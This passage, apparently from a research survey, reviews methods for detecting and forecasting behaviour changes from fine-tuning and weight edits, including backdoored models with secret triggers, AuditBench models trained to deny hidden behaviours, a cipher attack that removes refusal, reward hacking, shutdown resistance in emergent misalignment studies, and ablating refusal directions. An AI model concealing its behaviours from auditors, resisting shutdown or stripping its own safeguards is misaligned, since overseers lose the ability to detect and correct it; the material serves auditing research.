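Goel and colleagues tried to train the missing ability. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with copies of a model, each with a known change. In their main experiment, they trained 4,760 copies, each to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA or the Möbius strip. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers by replying to 270 questions as a fan of the topic.

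Each copy brings up its topic only if the user's message begins with a secret phrase, called its trigger, such as "Your SEP code is 432". When the code was wrong or missing, the fine-tuning penalised any departure from the original model's answers, so a user without the right code sees an ordinary assistant.

Next, Goel and colleagues trained a single further adapter on 4,660 of these copies. Let dᵢ be the weight difference of copy i, yᵢ its topic, q the question "What topic were you trained on?" and a the adapter's contribution to the weights. The training adjusts a to minimise the average over all copies of

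−log p(yᵢ | q, w + dᵢ + a)

The changes dᵢ stay fixed. Because the same adapter has to work for every copy, it can't succeed on new copies by memorising topics.

Finally, they added the adapter to the remaining 100 copies and asked each one the same question without the secret phrase. Another model rated each answer from 1 (little relation to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, they had a model guess the topic from each copy's ordinary replies.

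| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the copy for its topic, without the adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary replies | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary replies, with the secret phrase in each question | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Asking the copy for its topic, with the adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well without the secret phrase as an outsider given the phrase. An agent built on GPT-5.1 did badly without it, though it could send 20 messages of its choice to both the original model and the changed copy. Raising the limit to 100 messages on Qwen3-4B hardly helped. However, these outsiders had much less information, because they saw only text, while the adapter worked inside the changed network and had learned from thousands of solved cases.

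Adapters trained on more solved cases scored much higher. On Qwen3-4B, an adapter trained on 36 copies scored 2.32, one trained on 145 scored 3.78, and one trained on the full set scored 4.78 in that series of runs. Each copy took about 29 seconds to train and cost less than two cents.

A second experiment used the copies trained on news stories. The stories spread the content of a headline over many sentences without stating the headline itself. A new adapter learned to produce the headline, scoring 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma 3 4B. Without the adapter, asking a copy for a news story and summarising it scored almost as well, at 3.65 and 4.11. The adapter's large advantage therefore appears when ordinary use of the model doesn't reveal the change.

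### What the adapters miss

Adapters that reported the topics did not work for the triggers, even on the same copies. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Guessing would have averaged about 0.5 correct answers across all 500 attempts.

Goel and colleagues suggest, partly as speculation, that the two tasks differ as running a program differs from inverting it. The model only has to set off some version of the behaviour to name the topic, but to name the code it has to work backwards from the mechanism that recognises the code to the code itself. That can be hard, just as a program can easily check a password without making it easy to find. If this explanation is right, it matters for prediction, because someone who wants to know what a change will do also needs to know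 when it will do it.

A second weakness is that the adapters do poorly on kinds of change they weren't trained on. The adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 on Qwen3-4B's news copies, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on topics, both close to the bottom of the scale. Smaller differences from the training data mattered less. The topic adapter still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, and it also worked on changes made by larger LoRA adapters than any in its training. When fine-tuning altered all the weights, the score was still 4.58 on Gemma 3 4B but fell to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B.

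### Models trained to conceal the change

To address unfamiliar changes, Shenoy and colleagues used a larger model and a wider variety of changes. They trained their main introspection adapter on nearly 600 changed copies of Llama 3.3 70B in six categories, including harmful role-play, odd habits and behaviours that appear only in response to certain requests. They then added a second stage of training on pairs of reports about the same copy, one accurate and one less accurate, to reduce invented answers.

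They then tried the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as subtly furthering Russia's geopolitical interests. The models had been trained to deny these behaviours when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the introspection adapter as a tool, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier method that uses the network's internals. Allowing ten guesses is generous, but the adapter seems to generalise in a way that Goel's didn't.

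It also detected an attack that an inspection of the training data might miss. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, using only harmless or encrypted examples. Another model used the adapter's answers to compile five guesses for each fine-tuned model, and the guesses included the loss of refusal 57.8% of the time. The reports never mentioned the cipher, so, as with Goel's secret codes, the adapter revealed the behavior but not the input that triggers it.

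An earlier project had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the automatic scorer that some training methods use. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 behaviours, compared with two that the model reported without it. But the adapter never produced the explanation that connects these behaviours, that the model was seeking high scores, so it found some effects of the change but not the mechanism, as the first section defines those terms.

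Larger models gained more from the method. On new behaviours of familiar kinds, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Training on more categories also raised accuracy on familiar kinds of change, which reached 64.4% with seven categories. On AuditBench, the 14-billion-weight model reached only 10.0% with five categories and did not improve with more.

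When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter still often makes it falsely claim one, especially when the model is the unchanged original. The choice of training examples also affects what gets reported. Including harmless role-play in the training reduced the rate at which adapters named AuditBench's hidden behaviours from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the many harmless examples teach the adapter not to report harmful behaviour.

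### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, somebody chose a behaviour and then trained it in, but fine-tuning can also have unintended side effects. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes. They gave 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to each model and to the version from before fine-tuning, then scored how far the replies complied. The difference in scores showed whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in each category.

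They then trained two kinds of adapter, a standard introspection adapter and one they call DAIA, to make the models report these shifts. At each layer, DAIA receives the output of the original weights and the output of the fine-tuning separately, so it has direct access to the difference between them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for fine-tuned models that the adapters had not seen. The possible answers were "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier".

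| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model alone | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always the commonest answer in training | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Classifier on the hidden states | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
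| DAIA | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The models did worse than random guessing before training and much better after it, but always giving the most common answer would achieve most of that improvement. In new categories, the standard adapter was less accurate than this constant answer, and DAIA beat it by less than one percentage point on Gemma. Accuracy is a slightly harsh measure of the trained models, because a constant answer can score well without ever identifying the less common outcomes. On a score that weights the three outcomes equally, DAIA got 57.9 for Qwen3-14B in familiar categories, compared with 26.2 for the constant answer. However, the test sets had only about ten models per family, so modest differences between methods may not hold in larger tests.

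These are the most realistic results so far on describing side effects, but they are far weaker than the results for planted behaviours. A planted behaviour dominates its fine-tuning data, while a side effect can be a slight shift in how often a model refuses. Yoshida and colleagues also had to list the categories of side effect, and they did not ask the models to find any outside that list.

### Introspection or a trained decoder

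Whether these reports count as introspection depends partly on how one reads the arithmetic. The weights simply add up, so

(w + d) + a = (w + a) + d

The left side describes a changed model with an adapter that helps it describe itself, and the right side describes a trained interpreter, w + a, into which somebody has loaded a change. Goel and colleagues point out that both descriptions fit their method. Both refer to the same network, so the answers are the same.

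The evidence for introspection is that models need so little training to describe their weight changes. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues got 68.9% of the full adapter's performance from one that modifies a single layer with rank-one matrices. Even adding one fixed vector to the hidden states more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They conclude that the changed model already contained the information and that the adapter mostly helps the model report it. But they don't claim to have shown introspection as Binder and colleagues define it, which requires a model to have access to information about itself that others lack.

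Goel and colleagues argue that any information about a weight change must be privileged, since it doesn't appear in the prompt. That holds against an outsider who sees only the prompt, but one who has the weights can load the change into the same model, add the same adapter and get the same answer. The fairer comparison is with an outsider who has the same internal information. The classifier in the table above comes close, because it received the fine-tuned model's hidden states as the model processed the question. On new categories for models included in the training, it scored slightly better on average than DAIA. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone shows no clear practical advantage for the adapters. Their adapters can also write a description, which a classifier can't, but no equally informed outsider attempted that task.

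The adapters probably don't read weights directly. A standard adapter receives only a layer's input, so it can detect the change only through its effect on the hidden states while the model processes the question. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their method works on weights or hidden states, but an experiment by Yoshida and colleagues suggests hidden states. They took pairs of models whose safety had shifted in opposite directions and copied internal values from one to the other. The values that most affected the choice between "safer" and "riskier" were produced by the original weights of late feed-forward layers. Those weights are identical in both models, so the values must have differed because the hidden states entering those layers differed.

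This evidence fits a trained decoder better than introspection. The decoder probably needs so little training because it uses the model's own layers, which already respond to the change. A proper test of this conclusion would be to train a separate model to write descriptions of the change from the same hidden states.

### From reading a change to making one

Chen and colleagues trained a full copy of Qwen3-14B, the Imprint Reader, as a decoder that describes weight changes loaded into it. The changes came from fine-tuning the original model on a single fact or behaviour, drawn from 8,592 facts and about as many behaviours. The question, for example "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced", gave no hint of the subject. In a quarter of the training cases, the change was instead zero or random noise, and the correct reply was that nothing had been learned.

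Describing arbitrary changes turned out to be very hard. Chen and colleagues had the Reader produce 100 descriptions of each new change and counted a success if any of them was right. It succeeded for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. Even so, the Reader's probabilities were enough to tell changes apart statistically. It gave the correct description a probability about 13% higher per token, on average, with the matching change loaded than with another change of the same type.

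The same signal can run in the other direction, from a description to a change. Let b be a description such as a statement that the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, and let r be the Reader's weights. The loss for loading a change d is

ℓ(d) = −log p(b | q, r + d)

Its gradient at d = 0 shows which small weight changes would make the Reader more likely to produce the description. This is the same first-order forecast from calculus, applied to the likelihood of a sentence instead of a benchmark score. Because the Reader started as a copy of Qwen3-14B, each number in the gradient corresponds to a weight in the original model. Chen and colleagues used the gradient to edit that model, a method they call MetaEdit.

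In one test, they used the gradients to choose which rows of the original model's weight matrices to set to zero. The unedited model refused 57.9% of harmful requests. After they set 0.5% of the eligible rows to zero, it refused 64.1% when the description was about keeping safety boundaries and 55.4% when it was about relaxing them. Gradients from the original model, which had not been trained as the Reader, did not separate the two aims, so the Reader's training contributed something.

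In another experiment, they moved selected weights against the gradient for a description of better working habits. The model's overall score on a tool-use benchmark rose from 41.69% to 44.60%. A vague description, which said only that the model had learned to do the task better, raised the score to 43.68%, about two thirds of that gain. In maths, the description specified going back over earlier steps, and the edited model did this about twice as often as before. The description also mentioned verifying intermediate results, but expressions of this rose only from 0.563 to 0.577 per thousand tokens. The edited model solved one more problem in a set of 500 maths problems, a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

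MetaEdit comes closer to prediction than any of the adapters, because the gradient selects the edit before anyone runs the edited model. At most, it predicts that a named behaviour will become more common. It doesn't estimate the size of the increase or predict any effect on behaviours missing from the description.

### What a forecast would still need

With the introspection adapters, the model is already running on the changed weights when it is asked about them. By the definition in the first section, its answer is a measurement, although one that takes unusually little work. An engineer could load a proposed edit, ask the model what changed, and discard the edit if the answer was alarming, before running any benchmarks.

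That would require an adapter that can describe edits. The adapters here were trained on changes made by fine-tuning, and Goel's experiments suggest that they may fail on changes that are too different. The Imprint Reader was also trained on some random changes, but it learned to report that these had taught the model nothing. Random changes sometimes have effects, as Ling and colleagues' random edits did.

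An adapter can't be used to predict the effects of training in advance, because it needs the weight difference, which doesn't exist until training has finished. Before then, a forecaster has only the current weights, the training data and the results of earlier runs.

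## Forecasting what a round of training will do

In principle, a forecast made before training would first predict how the data will change the weights, then how the model will behave with the new weights. Most methods skip the first step and predict behaviour directly from the data.

Training on examples of a behaviour normally makes that behaviour more common, which is easy to predict. Changes outside the subject of the training data are much harder to predict.

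### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They praised Hitler and expressed hostility to humans, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The team had found this by chance. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

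Once the result was public, many people said they would have expected it. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, quotes Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, citing the survey in reply. The people surveyed did not know the outcome, so their ratings are better evidence than claims made afterwards. However, rating how surprising a result is tests foresight less well than predicting it.

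Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also causes the effect, and at higher rates than code does. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on these three subjects gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts on other subjects.

Anyone who knows these results can guess that training on a fourth kind of bad advice would have a similar effect, but the details are hard to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the outcome depends on seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples at first appeared to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely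 because their replies differed in length from those in the bad examples.

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature that makes a model more misaligned when researchers artificially activate it. In the pretraining data, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

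Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. If the whole model had switched to an evil character, its answers should be about equally evil wherever a prompt allows it. They recorded the original model's hidden states for 822 prompts and measured how far each was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more evil answers. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

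The figure of −0.73 makes the predictions look a little better than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each combination. It also mostly measures how well they predict where misalignment will appear, whereas a developer first needs to know whether a dataset will cause any.

### How well people guess

Researchers can't test forecasting methods properly on a handful of famous cases, so Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for more in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They generated datasets of about 150 examples and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each. They looked for datasets that seemed ordinary, and whose effect AI judges could not guess, but that made the model more likely to show a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user.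 The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read samples from 64 of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Most datasets caused several, and any of them counted as correct, so random guessing would score 50%. The researchers scored 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. When the only correct answer was the behaviour the search had aimed for, random guessing would score 12.5%, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%.

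GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% on the intended behaviour is better evidence that it learned something from the data than the 86% is. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so a forecaster who predicted this every time would have beaten the researchers without reading anything. GPT-5.6 Sol usually made the same prediction when it got the intended behaviour wrong.

Some datasets did not have the same side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. When an outcome changes from run to run, the best possible forecast is a probability. The side effects also depend on the model. Of the datasets whose side effect AI judges guessed correctly, 84% had it in all five other models tested, compared with 53% of those every judge got wrong. The surprising effects may just be weaker and harder to detect, but they may also depend more on the model's particular weights, in which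 case reading the data would not be enough to predict them.

Such surprises also happen in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite the example of Anthropic, which found only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset of business skills had made the model more dishonest.

### Calculating the effect of one example

Influence functions extend the calculus from the first section to training data. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, so that a small change d raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd. Now add one more training example with a small weight ε, and let g be the gradient of the loss on that example. The new minimum is where ½dᵀHd + εg·d is lowest, which is at

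d = −εH⁻¹g

If b is the gradient of some output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular sentence, that output changes by about

b·d = −εbᵀH⁻¹g

The calculation is easy to check for a model with a single weight w that has to match nine numbers whose average is 10. Its loss is half the average squared distance between w and the numbers, so training sets w to 10, and the curvature H is 1. Adding the number 20 as a tenth example gives g = −10 and ε = 1/9. The formula predicts that w will rise by 1.11, and it actually rises by 1. The prediction is slightly too high because the formula leaves out the curvature that the new example adds.

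A language model's H is far too large to invert, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential examples were related to the output in more abstract ways. But an example's influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed, so the method can give very different forecasts for two sentences that state the same fact.

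Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on several tasks and found that it did badly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹ and to fine-tuning that may not have reached a minimum. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour, so even an exact value of d might not help much. A round of fine-tuning is also a much larger change than adding one example, and its examples interact.

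### Calculating from hidden states

Other methods use the model's hidden states instead of estimating the weight change. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the best-known of these in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait, such as flattery. Finding one requires only a description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A program produces replies with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

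To forecast the effect of a dataset, let v be the persona vector scaled to length one, h(x, y) the hidden state for prompt x with the training reply y, and y′ the reply that the model would currently give. The forecast is based on the average over the dataset of

v·(h(x, y) − h(x, y′))

A positive value means the training replies show more of the trait than the model's own replies, so training should strengthen the trait. This forecast requires no training run, but it covers only traits that somebody has thought to describe.

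A direction found with one dataset may also fail to carry over to another. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted directions for misalignment from fine-tuned models. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

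Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast the effect of training without a description of the trait. They average the hidden states of the training examples at each layer, multiply the average by a number α, and add the result to the untrained model's hidden states while it answers test questions. They use its answers as the forecast. They tested the method on datasets that looked innocent but could give a model a new favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, in per cent.

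| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method got the sign right in three of the four cases and the size roughly right in two. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so even those two are not strict forecasts. GPT-4o read the data without this method and detected none of the changes.

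The failures are not very surprising, because the method, like concept injection, only shifts constant terms, while training can change how the layers respond to different inputs.

For training on preferences, where the data consists of pairs of preferred and rejected replies, theory does predict the ideal result. If π₀(y|x) is the original probability of reply y to prompt x, r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, the best possible model has

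π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.5, a reply whose reward is higher by 1 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternative, but we don't know what the data rewards. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) break hidden states down into many interpretable features and test which ones distinguish preferred from rejected replies. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, makes a model easier to trick into harmful answers. Unlike persona vectors, this method can flag a side effect that nobody named in advance, but somebody still has to look through the features and recognise the ones that matter.

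### Asking a model for the forecast

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of self-forecasting so far. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster receives sample training data, a description of the model and the model's current rate of misbehaviour, then estimates the probability that fine-tuning will raise that rate by more than harmless training would. The test used the five most capable models, with datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen. The rate rose in about 22% of the test cases.

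In the table, AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour rose than to one where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned | 0.448 | |
| Frontier models, by prompting | 0.48–0.65 | |
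| Inkling, an open model, untrained | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Formula combining the same four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Models that predicted the effects of their own fine-tuning did slightly worse than guessing. This doesn't necessarily mean they lack self-knowledge, because they were weaker than the frontier models, which also did badly. To test for privileged access, each model would have to predict the effects of fine-tuning on both itself and an equally capable model, as in *Looking Inward*.

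The best forecaster examines the data and estimates its effects in separate steps. An AI agent explores the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. Another model uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes towards each misbehaviour. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, then combines four numbers: the score for the misbehaviour in question, the highest score for any misbehaviour, how often this misbehaviour rose in past runs, and the model's current rate of it. The formula relies almost entirely on the highest score, which suggests that the misbehaviour the data encourages most is a good guide to whether others will increase, much as emergent misalignment would suggest.

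These forecasts generalise from past experiments and use hardly any information about the particular model. The current rate of misbehaviour scored only 0.410 when used alone. The forecasts' success is also moderate. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its probabilities had a worse Brier score than the roughly 0.17 that a forecaster who knew the overall rate would get by saying 22% every time.

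A useful forecast should also help developers choose better data. Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered data caused the least misbehaviour, or tied for the least, in all four models they trained. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

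### Training a model to forecast its own generalisation

If models can't make these forecasts untrained, one could train them to. One proposal starts with many small datasets. The trainer fine-tunes a copy of the model on each dataset and records how the copy answers questions on other subjects. The trainer then shows the original model some examples from the dataset, followed by one of the questions, and trains it to give the copy's answer. Let D be the examples, x the question, y the copy's answer and a the adapter that the trainer is adjusting. The training minimises the average of

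−log p(y | D, x, w + a)

Someone can then show the model examples from a new dataset and read the forecast from its answers. Models that haven't been trained to do this are bad at it, because examples in a prompt do not have the same effect as training on them. For instance, bad code in a prompt does not produce emergent misalignment.

In early trials on harmful advice about 100 subjects, the method worked for a model with four billion weights and failed for one with half a billion. It has not yet passed a hard test. It is now easy to guess that harmful advice on one subject leads to harmful advice on another. The stranger cases from earlier research would be harder to predict, but models of up to 14 billion weights did not reproduce them. The collection by Ye and colleagues could provide a hard test, since its side effects appear in a model with only 1.7 billion weights.

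The method would also need to be compared with an outsider trained on the same records, since Inkling's improvement from 0.553 to 0.682 shows that an outsider can learn something from past outcomes.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

A model might also use a forecast without ever stating it, by choosing training data that will improve it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to do this with a method called SEAL. They call the model's output a self-edit, though the weights change through ordinary fine-tuning. To teach Qwen2.5-7B facts from short passages, each round went as follows:

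1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. It does this five times for each of 50 passages.
2. For each list, a program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the list and the passage, three times with different random seeds.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. For each passage, the program keeps the list whose copies answered best.
5. The program fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning lists, so that it will write more like them.

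A round therefore takes 750 fine-tuning runs, about six hours on two high-end processors. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new passages, either one at a time or all together. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and Qwen's lists before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
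| The passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and Qwen's lists after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B chose settings for training on visual puzzles, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5% (29 of 40 attempts on eight new puzzles).

### A forecast or a habit

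After training with SEAL, the model writes better lists for new passages at the first attempt, so SEAL is more than blind search. The model has learned something about which texts make good training data, but it is unclear whether it predicts the effect of a particular list on its own weights or has only picked up a style that usually works.

Most of the evidence suggests that the model learned a style of writing. Without any SEAL training, asking the model for a "long list" of implications gave 49.3%, and asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%. Both beat the 47.0% that SEAL achieved with the original instruction. Training with SEAL on these two instructions raised the results to 51.8% and 55.6% respectively, so length alone doesn't explain the whole gain. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model quickly settles on writing short facts that are easy to learn.

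The result of the puzzle experiment is even easier to explain as a habit. The researchers chose puzzles that could be solved with good training settings, and one human-designed configuration solved all eight. The model could therefore succeed by learning one good configuration and using it for every puzzle.

Zweiger and colleagues also note that the value of a list depends on the current weights, which are too large to put in the prompt. They had to score new lists in every round because old scores may not hold for the changed model. Blandfort and Pawar found the same problem in self-prediction.

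To test this, researchers could ask the model, before any fine-tuning, to rank its five lists for each passage by how much it predicts each will help. If its ranking matched the results better than an equally capable outsider's ranking did, that would be evidence that the model was using self-knowledge to forecast. Zweiger and colleagues did not report such a test.

SEAL also rewards a self-edit only for its intended effect. The reward questions cover only the current passage, so a self-edit that erased older knowledge could score as well as one that preserved it. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn a series of passages, with a new self-edit for each, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined over eight updates, though it did not collapse. They suggest penalising such losses in the reward, which would mean re-testing the model on earlier material after each trial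 update.

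## Side effects of editing weights directly

Someone who edits a network's weights directly, without training, knows the exact weight change before running the edited network. They don't have to predict how a dataset will change the weights, as they would with training. They still have to predict how the edit will change the network's behavior, including any unintended effects. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to change single facts in language models without affecting anything else.

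### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats the feed-forward part of a layer as a store of keys and values. When the model reads the last token of a name such as "Space Needle", the first feed-forward matrix and a nonlinear function produce a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. A second matrix W turns the key into a value Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state and which carries what the model has stored about the subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME changes only W, so that the same key returns a different value:

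1. The program shows the model the name after about 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys to get k.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output. A penalty keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is from drifting.
3. It writes the new matrix in a single calculation.

The calculation is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

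The correction, v − Wk, is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the layer currently returns. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly the layer's keys use each direction and each pair of directions. The vector C⁻¹k determines which other keys receive some of the correction, and the denominator scales the change so that k receives exactly the full correction. The added matrix is one column times one row, so the change has rank one. Of all the weight matrices that return v for k, the edited one changes the values of the other keys least, measured by total squared error.

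The same formula gives the side effect on any other key k′. Its value moves by the correction multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose that keys have two coordinates, C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and k = (1, 1). The key (1, 0) then receives 20% of the correction and the key (0, 1) receives 80%. If the editor ignored C, each would receive 50%. ROME shifts the disturbance towards the second coordinate because ordinary text uses it less, and this lowers the average squared disturbance from 1.25 to 0.8 times the squared correction.

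The multiplier should be close to 1 for a different question about the same subject. ROME computes the key from the subject's name, averaged over random preceding texts, so the key hardly depends on what the question asks. A question about the Space Needle's architect will produce nearly the same key as one about its city, and so will receive nearly the whole correction.

Single edits did well in the original tests, which covered 7,500 false facts written one at a time into GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The edited model almost always ranked the new answer above the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, it still ranked the correct answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same facts lowered that figure to 40.4%. However, an edit works in only one direction, so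 changing the Space Needle's city does not change the model's answer when someone asks for the city's famous landmark.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, copied one hidden state back from a run without the noise, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. Averaged over many facts, recovery at the last token of the name was largest in the middle layers. Edits also worked best there, so it seemed that the best place to edit a fact was where it was stored.

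Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and then edited each fact at nine layers. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

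Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, other measures of success, and edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact. In the most favourable set-up, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact, so editing one can override what the others contribute.

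Tracing did not predict which edit would work best, so finding the best layer required trying several. Tracing may well still describe correctly how the unedited model recalls a fact.

### Removing a direction

Other edits target a behaviour. If a behaviour goes with a direction u in the hidden states, as refusal does, an editor can stop a matrix from writing along u:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

Setting α = 1 removes the matrix's output along u, and a smaller α only reduces it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made edits of this kind to smaller networks in 2026.

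The effect on any input x follows in two lines. Let y = Wx be the old output. The new output is

y − α(uᵀy)u

so the output moves by α times its own component along u. Because u has length one, the squared size of the movement is α²(uᵀy)². Averaged over many inputs, that is

α²uᵀΣu

where Σ is the average of yyᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the layer's outputs. An editor can measure Σ by running the unchanged model on ordinary text, so this is a true forecast.

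Suppose a layer has two output coordinates and produces (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) equally often. Σ is then diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and the average squared length of an output is 10. Fully removing u = (0.6, 0.8) causes an average squared disturbance of 0.36 × 9 + 0.64 × 1 = 3.88, or 39% of the total. Fully removing (0, 1) causes a disturbance of 1, or 10%. Setting α to 0.5 divides both disturbances by four.

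These figures are exact for the edited layer if it receives the same inputs as before, which it does in a single pass through the network. Once the edited model generates a different token, that token becomes part of the input, so the layer's inputs change in later passes.

The forecast also leaves out how later layers use the output. Suppose a later layer in the example depends only on whether the second coordinate is positive. Removing (0, 1) removes just 10% of the output's squared length, but all of the information that layer uses. If no later layer uses the second coordinate, the same edit has no effect downstream.

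### From the layer to the loss

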